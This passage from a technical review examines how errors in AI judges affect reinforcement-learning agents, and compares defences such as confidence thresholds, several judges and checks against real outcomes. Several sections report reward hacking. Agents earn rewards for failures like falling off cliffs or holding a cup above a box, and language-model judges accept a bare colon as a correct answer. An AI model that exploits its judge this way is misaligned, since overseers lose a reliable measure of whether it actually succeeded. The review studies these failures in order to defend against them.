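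François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, had earlier said that a fair set-up can use general settings available to every customer, but not software built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. His remarks are quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

While playing, GPT-6 Astra kept notes in a compact shorthand of its own, recording the rules it had discovered, the current level and the lengths of the moving parts. These notes resemble the written beliefs in posterior sampling, but nobody had prescribed the procedure. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the ability impressive and asks how robust it is outside such tests. The studies of bandits and evidence-gathering above used earlier or smaller models, so they don't show how well GPT-6 Astra would do on those tasks.

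### When a separate policy is still worth training

An agent that can work out a new game in a few hundred actions has little need for millions of steps of trial and error. A separate policy is still useful if the agent has to make a great many decisions, or make them quickly. Let F be the cost of training the policy, c the cost of one decision by the language model and p the cost of one decision by the policy. Training pays for itself after

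N = F / (c − p)

decisions. Arumugam and Griffiths paid $0.11 for eight episodes on the lock, or 24 digits, which is about half a cent per digit. Suppose that training a small policy costs $2,000 and running it costs almost nothing. It would pay for itself after about 400,000 decisions. A game-playing agent that acts ten times a second makes that many in 11 hours, while an office agent that makes 100 decisions a day would take 11 years. Prices change quickly, but the number of decisions can differ by far more between one use and another.

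A language model can be too slow for a task, whatever it costs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model took roughly 40 minutes per task on a set of computer tasks, about half as long as its predecessor. That may be acceptable for filling in forms, but not for a game that continues while the agent thinks. Writing a strategy before every action adds to the delay, as Szot and colleagues acknowledge.

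Training a smaller language model is a compromise between the two. SIMA 2's player, for example, is a small Gemini model that could do little in its games before training. Faisal reports that the winning entry in the ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56% and can run offline.

Fine motor control remains the clearest case for a separate policy, because the movements are fast and hard to put into words. In Szot and colleagues' simulated home, the language model chose ready-made skills such as picking up an object, and the task did not include controlling the movements. SayCan divides the work in the same way on a real robot. PEAR's language model did learn to control a simulated robot, but a simulator, unlike the real world, can be paused until the model answers.

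The two approaches can also be combined. Harris and Slivkins asked language models to suggest a few promising options from a very large set, such as films to recommend or titles for a scientific abstract. A standard bandit algorithm could then try the suggestions and track their rewards. The suggestions were much better than those from methods without a language model. The model's general knowledge shortens the list, and the algorithm compares the rewards reliably with very little computation. As with the customer's problem, though, the algorithm cannot find a good option that the model left off the list.

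## Which errors in these signals do most harm, and what limits them?

A judge that is usually right can still give most of its rewards to failures. Suppose an agent succeeds on 5% of its attempts, and the judge misjudges 9% of successes and 9% of failures, as LMA3's reward function did. Of 10,000 attempts, 500 succeed, and the judge rewards 455 of them. It also rewards 855 of the 9,500 failures, so only about 35% of the rewarded attempts are real successes.

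Suppose the agent earns a reward only if two such judges both accept the attempt. If their errors are independent, both accept 414 of the successes and 77 of the failures, so about 84% of the rewarded attempts are real successes. If the judges make identical mistakes, adding the second leaves that share at 35%. If each repeats 60% of the other's mistakes, the share is 46%.

The result also depends on how often the agent succeeds.

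| Agent's success rate | Real successes among rewarded attempts, one judge | Two judges with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 34% |
| 5% | 35% | 84% |
| 20% | 72% | 96% |
| 50% | 91% | 99% |

The rewards are therefore least trustworthy early in training, when most attempts fail. False positives cause most of the problem. At a success rate of 5%, cutting the false positive rate from 9% to 1% would raise the share of rewarded attempts that actually succeeded from 35% to 83%, while removing every false negative would raise it only to 37%.

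### Agents that did better with a novelty bonus

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, found that an agent can do worse with a judge that gives wrong rewards than with no judge. They trained agents on Crafter, Montezuma's Revenge and a MiniGrid task that requires touching several objects in the right order. Each agent had a fixed list of instructions, and a vision-language model scored how well its behaviour matched the current instruction. The two scoring methods were Pixl2R, which used only the latest image, and a variant of ELLM that used a series of images.

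| Reward added to the task's own | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM variant | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

Both scoring methods used CLIP, a 2021 model that converts images and sentences into embeddings. The reward was the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and the sentence's. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on recordings of expert play, and also tried X-CLIP, a 2022 video model, which did no better. Models of this generation cannot reason about an attempt or answer questions about it, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a 2026 model would judge one.

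Huang and colleagues trace the wrong rewards to two weaknesses of cosine similarity. Sentences with similar words have similar embeddings even if they describe different outcomes, such as taking a red pill and taking a blue one. Similarity is also a poor measure of order and completion. If the instruction is to pick up a tool and then repair a machine, an agent can earn a high score by only picking up the tool.

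To test for these weaknesses, the researchers altered matching pairs of recordings and instructions so that they no longer matched. They played recordings backwards, added "do not" to instructions, swapped the order of two tasks or removed one. The similarity scores stayed high. During training on Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards across large areas of the screen, and even for falling off cliffs.

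A good result on held-out examples did not prevent this. In Crafter, 98% of the examples that the fine-tuned model accepted were correct, but the agents trained on its rewards still did badly. The examples came from expert play, and a beginner gets into situations that experts avoid. The fixed instructions also held the agents back, for example by not covering what to do when a zombie attacked, so Crafter is not a clean test of reward errors.

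### False positives against false negatives

Huang and colleagues next replaced the vision-language model with programs that read the game's internal state, to control the errors. In one test, they either removed the rewards for a percentage of subgoals or added small rewards at the same percentage of places on the map. The added rewards lowered the agents' scores more. This comparison is uneven, because 10% of a map contains far more places than 10% of a short list of subgoals.

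Another test used three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent had to leave through a particular door. The learning score in the table is higher if the agent starts earning rewards sooner.

| Rewards besides the task's own | Success rate | Learning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – |
| Correct instruction rewards | 100% | 0.287 |
| Novelty bonus | 100% | 0.550 |
| Novelty bonus and correct instruction rewards | 100% | 0.608 |
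| Novelty bonus and instruction rewards that also pay near each target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Novelty bonus and instruction rewards that pay in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

When the program rewarded agents for following instructions in any order, they kept walking towards the door, as the last instruction said to do, without first collecting the key. When it also rewarded them for being near each target, an agent could earn a reward while falling off a cliff beside one.

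Huang and colleagues treat the agent with only a novelty bonus as a case in which the judge misses every success. That agent did much better than the agents with false positives, so they conclude that false positives do more harm than false negatives. But false negatives were tolerable only because the novelty bonus led the agent to the door anyway. In the first two rows of the table, where there is no novelty bonus, the agent's success rate was 0% without instruction rewards and 100% with correct ones.

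### The argument from pessimism

Huang and colleagues also use a 2021 analysis by Cheng and colleagues to give a theoretical reason to worry about false positives. Let V*(s) be the highest expected return from state s, and let the heuristic h(s) be the estimate of V*(s) implied by the judge's rewards. Suppose the reward for reaching the goal is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent is ten steps away. V* is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If the judge wrongly accepts an instruction as complete, the agent may appear to be only four steps away, which would make h 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A false positive therefore makes h an overestimate of V*, while a false negative makes it an underestimate.

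A heuristic is pessimistic if, in every state,

h(s) ≤ maxₐ [r(s, a) + γ E h(s′)]

where s′ is the next state. This means that h never promises more than the agent can get from its next reward and the estimate that follows. The loss from training on the heuristic has two parts, called regret and bias. The bias is at most (1 − β)γ times the sum of two terms:

- E_best Σ (βγ)ᵗ⁻¹ [V*(s_t) − h(s_t)]
- E_agent Σ γᵗ⁻¹ [h(s_t) − Ṽ(s_t)]

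Here Ṽ is the highest expected return once the heuristic has changed the rewards, and β is a number from 0 to 1 that gives the heuristic less weight the higher β is. The top line adds up underestimates along the path of the best policy. The bottom line adds up overestimates along the agent's own path, and it cannot exceed zero if the heuristic is pessimistic. Overestimating a single state can break the pessimism condition, and the agent may then visit that state more often, which increases the bottom line further.

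The argument assumes that completing an instruction always corresponds to reaching certain states. It also compares upper limits on the bias, and a higher limit doesn't prove the actual loss is greater. More importantly, it leaves out regret, which measures how far the agent falls short of the best policy for the rewards it receives. A missing reward does much of its harm by increasing regret, because the agent may never find the behaviour that the judge should have rewarded.

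### BIMI

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose is BIMI, short for binary mutual information. It replaces the continuous similarity score with

r = max(1[similarity ≥ q] − f, 0)

where the bracket is 1 if the similarity reaches the threshold q and 0 otherwise. The agent can earn this reward once per instruction. The frequency f is the share of steps in the previous round of training at which the model judged the instruction complete. If the model detected "climb the ladder" at 40% of steps, the reward is only 0.6, but if it did so at 2% of steps, the reward is 0.98.

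The researchers set q so that about 90% of known successes pass. This limits false negatives on similar examples to about 10% but does not guarantee any particular false positive rate, because the calculation uses no failed attempts.

| Reward added to the task's own | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R with BIMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
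| ELLM variant with BIMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with BIMI, and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM variant with BIMI, and novelty bonus | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

BIMI tripled Pixl2R's score in MiniGrid, but alone it never beat the novelty bonus. Compared with the novelty bonus alone, combining it with BIMI improved results by 53% to 60% in Montezuma's Revenge, made little difference in MiniGrid and did much worse in Crafter. Crafter's player has to eat and drink repeatedly to survive, and subtracting f reduces the reward for these frequent successes.

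### When a missing reward does more harm

A false negative can keep an agent from ever learning a skill, as when ELLM's agent received no reward for making a wooden pickaxe. If the judge rejects a skill every time, the agent never gets the reward for it, whereas random misses only delay the reward. For example, if an agent succeeds on 5% of attempts and the judge misses 9% of those successes at random, the first deserved reward takes 22 attempts on average instead of 20.

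Even when errors are random, false positives are not always the more harmful kind. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled the effect of such errors on GRPO, which compares the rewards within a group of attempts. Their main quantity is

J = true positive rate − false positive rate

For the judge with 9% errors in both directions, J is 0.91 − 0.09, or 0.82. Let p be the probability that an attempt fails. In the model, it changes at the rate

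dp/dt = −η (J / σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, failures become rarer and noise only slows the process. If J is negative, training makes the agent worse. Rad and colleagues found the same change of direction at J = 0 when they trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to write Python programs with deliberately corrupted rewards.

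The next table uses this formula to compare the speed of learning with the speed under a perfect judge.

| Judge's random errors | Agent succeeds on 5% of attempts | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% false positives only | 58% | 91% | 95% |
| 9% false negatives only | 95% | 91% | 58% |
| 9% of each | 53% | 82% | 53% |

False positives slow learning most when success is rare, because a real success no longer stands out from the other attempts in its group. False negatives slow it most when success is common, because they make the agent's few remaining failures harder to distinguish from its successes. Even with a perfect judge, the failure rate stays at 100% if the agent never produces a correct attempt.

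Experiments have not settled which kind of error is worse in general. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, cite work on mathematical problems in which reducing false negatives helped. They also varied the two error rates separately in their own programming experiments, but could not tell which error was worse because each one affected a whole group of attempts at once. In that case, swapping the two rates leaves the training signal essentially unchanged.

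### Random errors and errors an agent can seek out

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, explain why random errors do limited damage. They analysed REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes actions more likely if high returns followed them. Each update is an estimate ĝ of the policy gradient g, the direction of change that raises the expected return fastest. Suppose every observed reward contains an error with a mean of zero and a variance of σ², drawn independently of what the agent has done. Then, averaging over K attempts of H steps each,

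E[ĝ] = g

Var[ĝ] ≤ V₀ + σ²HW² / [K(1 − γ)²]

where V₀ is the variance without reward errors, and W² measures how strongly a single action can affect the update. The errors push each action's probability up as often as down, so the update is right on average but noisier. Doubling the number of attempts halves the limit on the extra variance.

A false positive only ever adds reward, so a judge's errors need not average zero. But a similar argument applies if the error rates are the same for every kind of behaviour and the judge gives one verdict per attempt. The expected reward is then

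false positive rate + J × r

where r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The constant at the front benefits all attempts equally and has no effect on the gradient. With 9% errors in each direction, the gradient shrinks to 82% of its correct size but keeps its direction. An agent can therefore learn even when only 35% of its rewarded attempts are real successes.

The situation changes if the error depends on what the agent does. Let B(θ) be the total discounted error that a policy with parameters θ can expect to collect. Timor and colleagues show that

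E[ĝ] = g + ∇B(θ)

The added term points towards policies that collect more undeserved reward, and no amount of averaging removes it.

Suppose a robot must put a cup in a box, and in 9% of its failures it holds the cup just above the box. The judge always accepts this, rejects every other failure and accepts 91% of real successes. Its measured false positive rate is 9%, the same as before. But holding the cup above the box now earns a reward every time, more often than finishing the task. If the robot learns to fail only in this way, the false positive rate rises to 100% and J falls to −0.09. The NetHack agent that hallucinated the oracle exploited a repeatable error of this kind.

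Experiments with random errors fit this account. Plesner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems and reversed all the test results in randomly chosen groups of attempts. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the final score was within 1 percentage point of the score with correct rewards. It was 2 points lower at 30% and substantially lower at 40%. The smallest of these differences is within the uncertainty, and a loss of almost 3 points at 20% is still plausible.

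The pattern of errors mattered as well as the rate. At a 10% error rate, reversing the rewards for whole groups gave a final score of 0.883, against 0.884 with correct rewards. Reversing the results of individual attempts gave 0.863, and reversing individual tests gave 0.852, each over only two runs. A reversed group produces one update in the wrong direction, which other groups outweigh. Reversing individual results changes which attempts within a group appear best.

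If errors are random, many cheap judgements can give less noise than a few accurate ones for the same money. Timor and colleagues show that the noise from a fixed labelling budget is smallest when cσ²(c) is smallest, where c is the cost of judging one attempt and σ²(c) is the variance of the errors at that cost. Judgements that cost four times as much are therefore worth buying if they cut the variance by 90%, but not if they only halve it. This calculation leaves out the cost of the attempts, which can be large for a robot, and it does not apply to systematic errors.

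Rewards also seem easier to learn than an environment's behaviour. In a small artificial environment, Timor and colleagues found that ten times as much training data cut a reward model's error by about 89%, but a world model's error by only about 22%. A reward model predicts a single number, while a world model has to predict a whole state. Extra data may therefore be more useful for the world model when an agent trains on imagined rollouts.

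### Current judges under training pressure

Newer judges still make errors that agents can exploit. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-VL-8B, a recent vision-language model, to judge a simulated robot arm on a nut-assembly task. The judge's rewards rose during training, but the robot did not complete the task in any of five runs. The judge often counted picking up the nut as success.

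In programming, Plesner and colleagues replaced real tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model reached a final score of 0.869, close to the 0.884 from real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the rewards from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, so a low false-negative rate did not ensure successful training. Each judge was used in only one run and judged different programs, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

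A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of examples is a useful but incomplete guide to its quality. *RoboReward* tested 22 vision-language models as judges on recordings of real robots and found that more accurate judges generally led to better-trained robots.

*RoboReward* (2026) reports that even small mistakes affected the result. Its own 8-billion-parameter judge was the most accurate, but when Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues used it to train a simulated arm on four other tasks, the arm learned none of them.

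Language models that judge written answers can accept answers with no content. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4o accepted a single colon as a correct answer up to 35% of the time. Two open models with about 70 billion parameters accepted the words "Thought process:" 60% to 90% of the time. An agent rewarded for such an answer would have little incentive to solve the problem.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on tasks with images and text. Reward hacking was less common in larger models, but it did not disappear. It was also less common when the reward took the correct answer into account. Rewarding models for mentioning certain keywords as evidence sometimes created new shortcuts.

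Exploitation is not inevitable either. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tasks whose tests accept some incorrect programs. In three families of models, the share of false positives did not grow during training, and in one it shrank. This agrees with the theory of Rad and colleagues, since the tests still separated correct programs from incorrect ones on average. But close to half of the reward that the weak tests gave in error went to programs with real bugs, mostly on particular tasks, so an acceptable average can hide serious errors on some tasks.

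### Comparing the defences

| Defence | Main cost | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | More false negatives, and some labelled attempts to set it | Mistakes the judge makes with high confidence |
| Abstention | Fewer attempts to learn from | Confident mistakes, and skills the judge is always unsure about |
| Several judges | An extra query for each judge, and more false negatives | Mistakes the judges share |
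| Fading the signal | Almost nothing, but the task needs a reward of its own | Time lost before the signal fades |
| Checks against real outcomes | People's time or extra equipment throughout training | Errors too rare to appear in the sample |

A confidence threshold is simple to apply and directly reduces false positives. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm partly on attempts generated by a video world model. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL judged these attempts, and the robot learned to imitate the accepted ones. When Qwen3-VL gave plain yes-or-no answers on 40 hand-labelled attempts, it wrongly accepted 8 of 18 failures and rejected 7 of 22 successes. The researchers therefore accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced the false positives.

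With only 18 failures among the 40 attempts, the true false positive rate for plain answers could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 69%. The full system raised the robot's average success rate on five real tasks from 46.0% to 86.8%, compared with 75.2% for a robot that imitated only its real successes. Guo and colleagues did not train a robot without the threshold, so how much the threshold contributed to this gain is unknown.

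Better wording can also make a judge stricter. Gumbsch and colleagues had a second vision-language model rewrite the judge's instruction, using three to ten demonstrations of the task. They scored each version by

true negative rate + 0.01 × true positive rate

which makes avoiding false positives far more important than recognising every success. On a task of moving a can, the false positive rate fell from 26.1% to 0%, and the share of successes that the judge recognised fell from 100% to 68.8%. The robot nevertheless learned better. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the rewritten instruction worked about as well as a success check designed by hand.

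This is good evidence for accepting some false negatives in exchange for fewer false positives, with two reservations. The researchers measured the 0% on the same demonstrations they had used to choose the wording. The robots also learned from demonstrations, so they already had examples of success when the judge missed one. An agent without demonstrations might not learn as well from a judge that misses 31% of successes.

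A fixed threshold may also become too lenient as the agent improves. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a system for locating objects in images that requires a closer match as training goes on, so that a rough answer is no longer enough.

Abstention leaves doubtful attempts out of training, whereas a threshold counts them as failures, which can discourage good behaviour. Abstention helps only if the judge's confidence indicates whether its labels are correct. For example, discarding Flamingo's doubtful labels helped much more after the model had seen labelled examples.

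Additional judges are worth adding only if they make different mistakes. The second language model in AgentHER added little. A camera-based judge and a sensor in the robot's gripper would probably share fewer errors than two language models trained on similar text.

Fading out the signal is useful when the task has its own reward. In the scheme that Huang and colleagues adopt, the heuristic's weight is 1 − β, and β rises from 0 to 1 over training, so the agent finishes by learning from the task's reward alone. Fading cannot help an agent like SIMA 2 in its ASKA experiments, where the only reward came from the judge.

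Checks against real outcomes have the best support, because they can expose errors that all the judges share. They can also help correct the source of the errors. When Guo and colleagues trained their world model only on expert demonstrations, it predicted success in 11 of 20 interactions that had failed. After they added the robot's own attempts, including its failures, to the training data, the model made this error in 1 of 20. Collecting these attempts took two rounds of 50 real trials per task, and a person recorded whether each one succeeded.

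Finding false positives takes relatively few checks. If one trick accounts for 10% of the rewarded attempts, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including it. False negatives are much harder to find. With the judge from the opening calculation, only about one in 190 rejected attempts is a real success, so a person might watch hundreds of failures before finding one. Both kinds of check need repeating, because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns. In the run with the 4-billion-parameter judge, the score on real tests peaked after 39 steps, but the judge's rewards gave no sign that training should stop.
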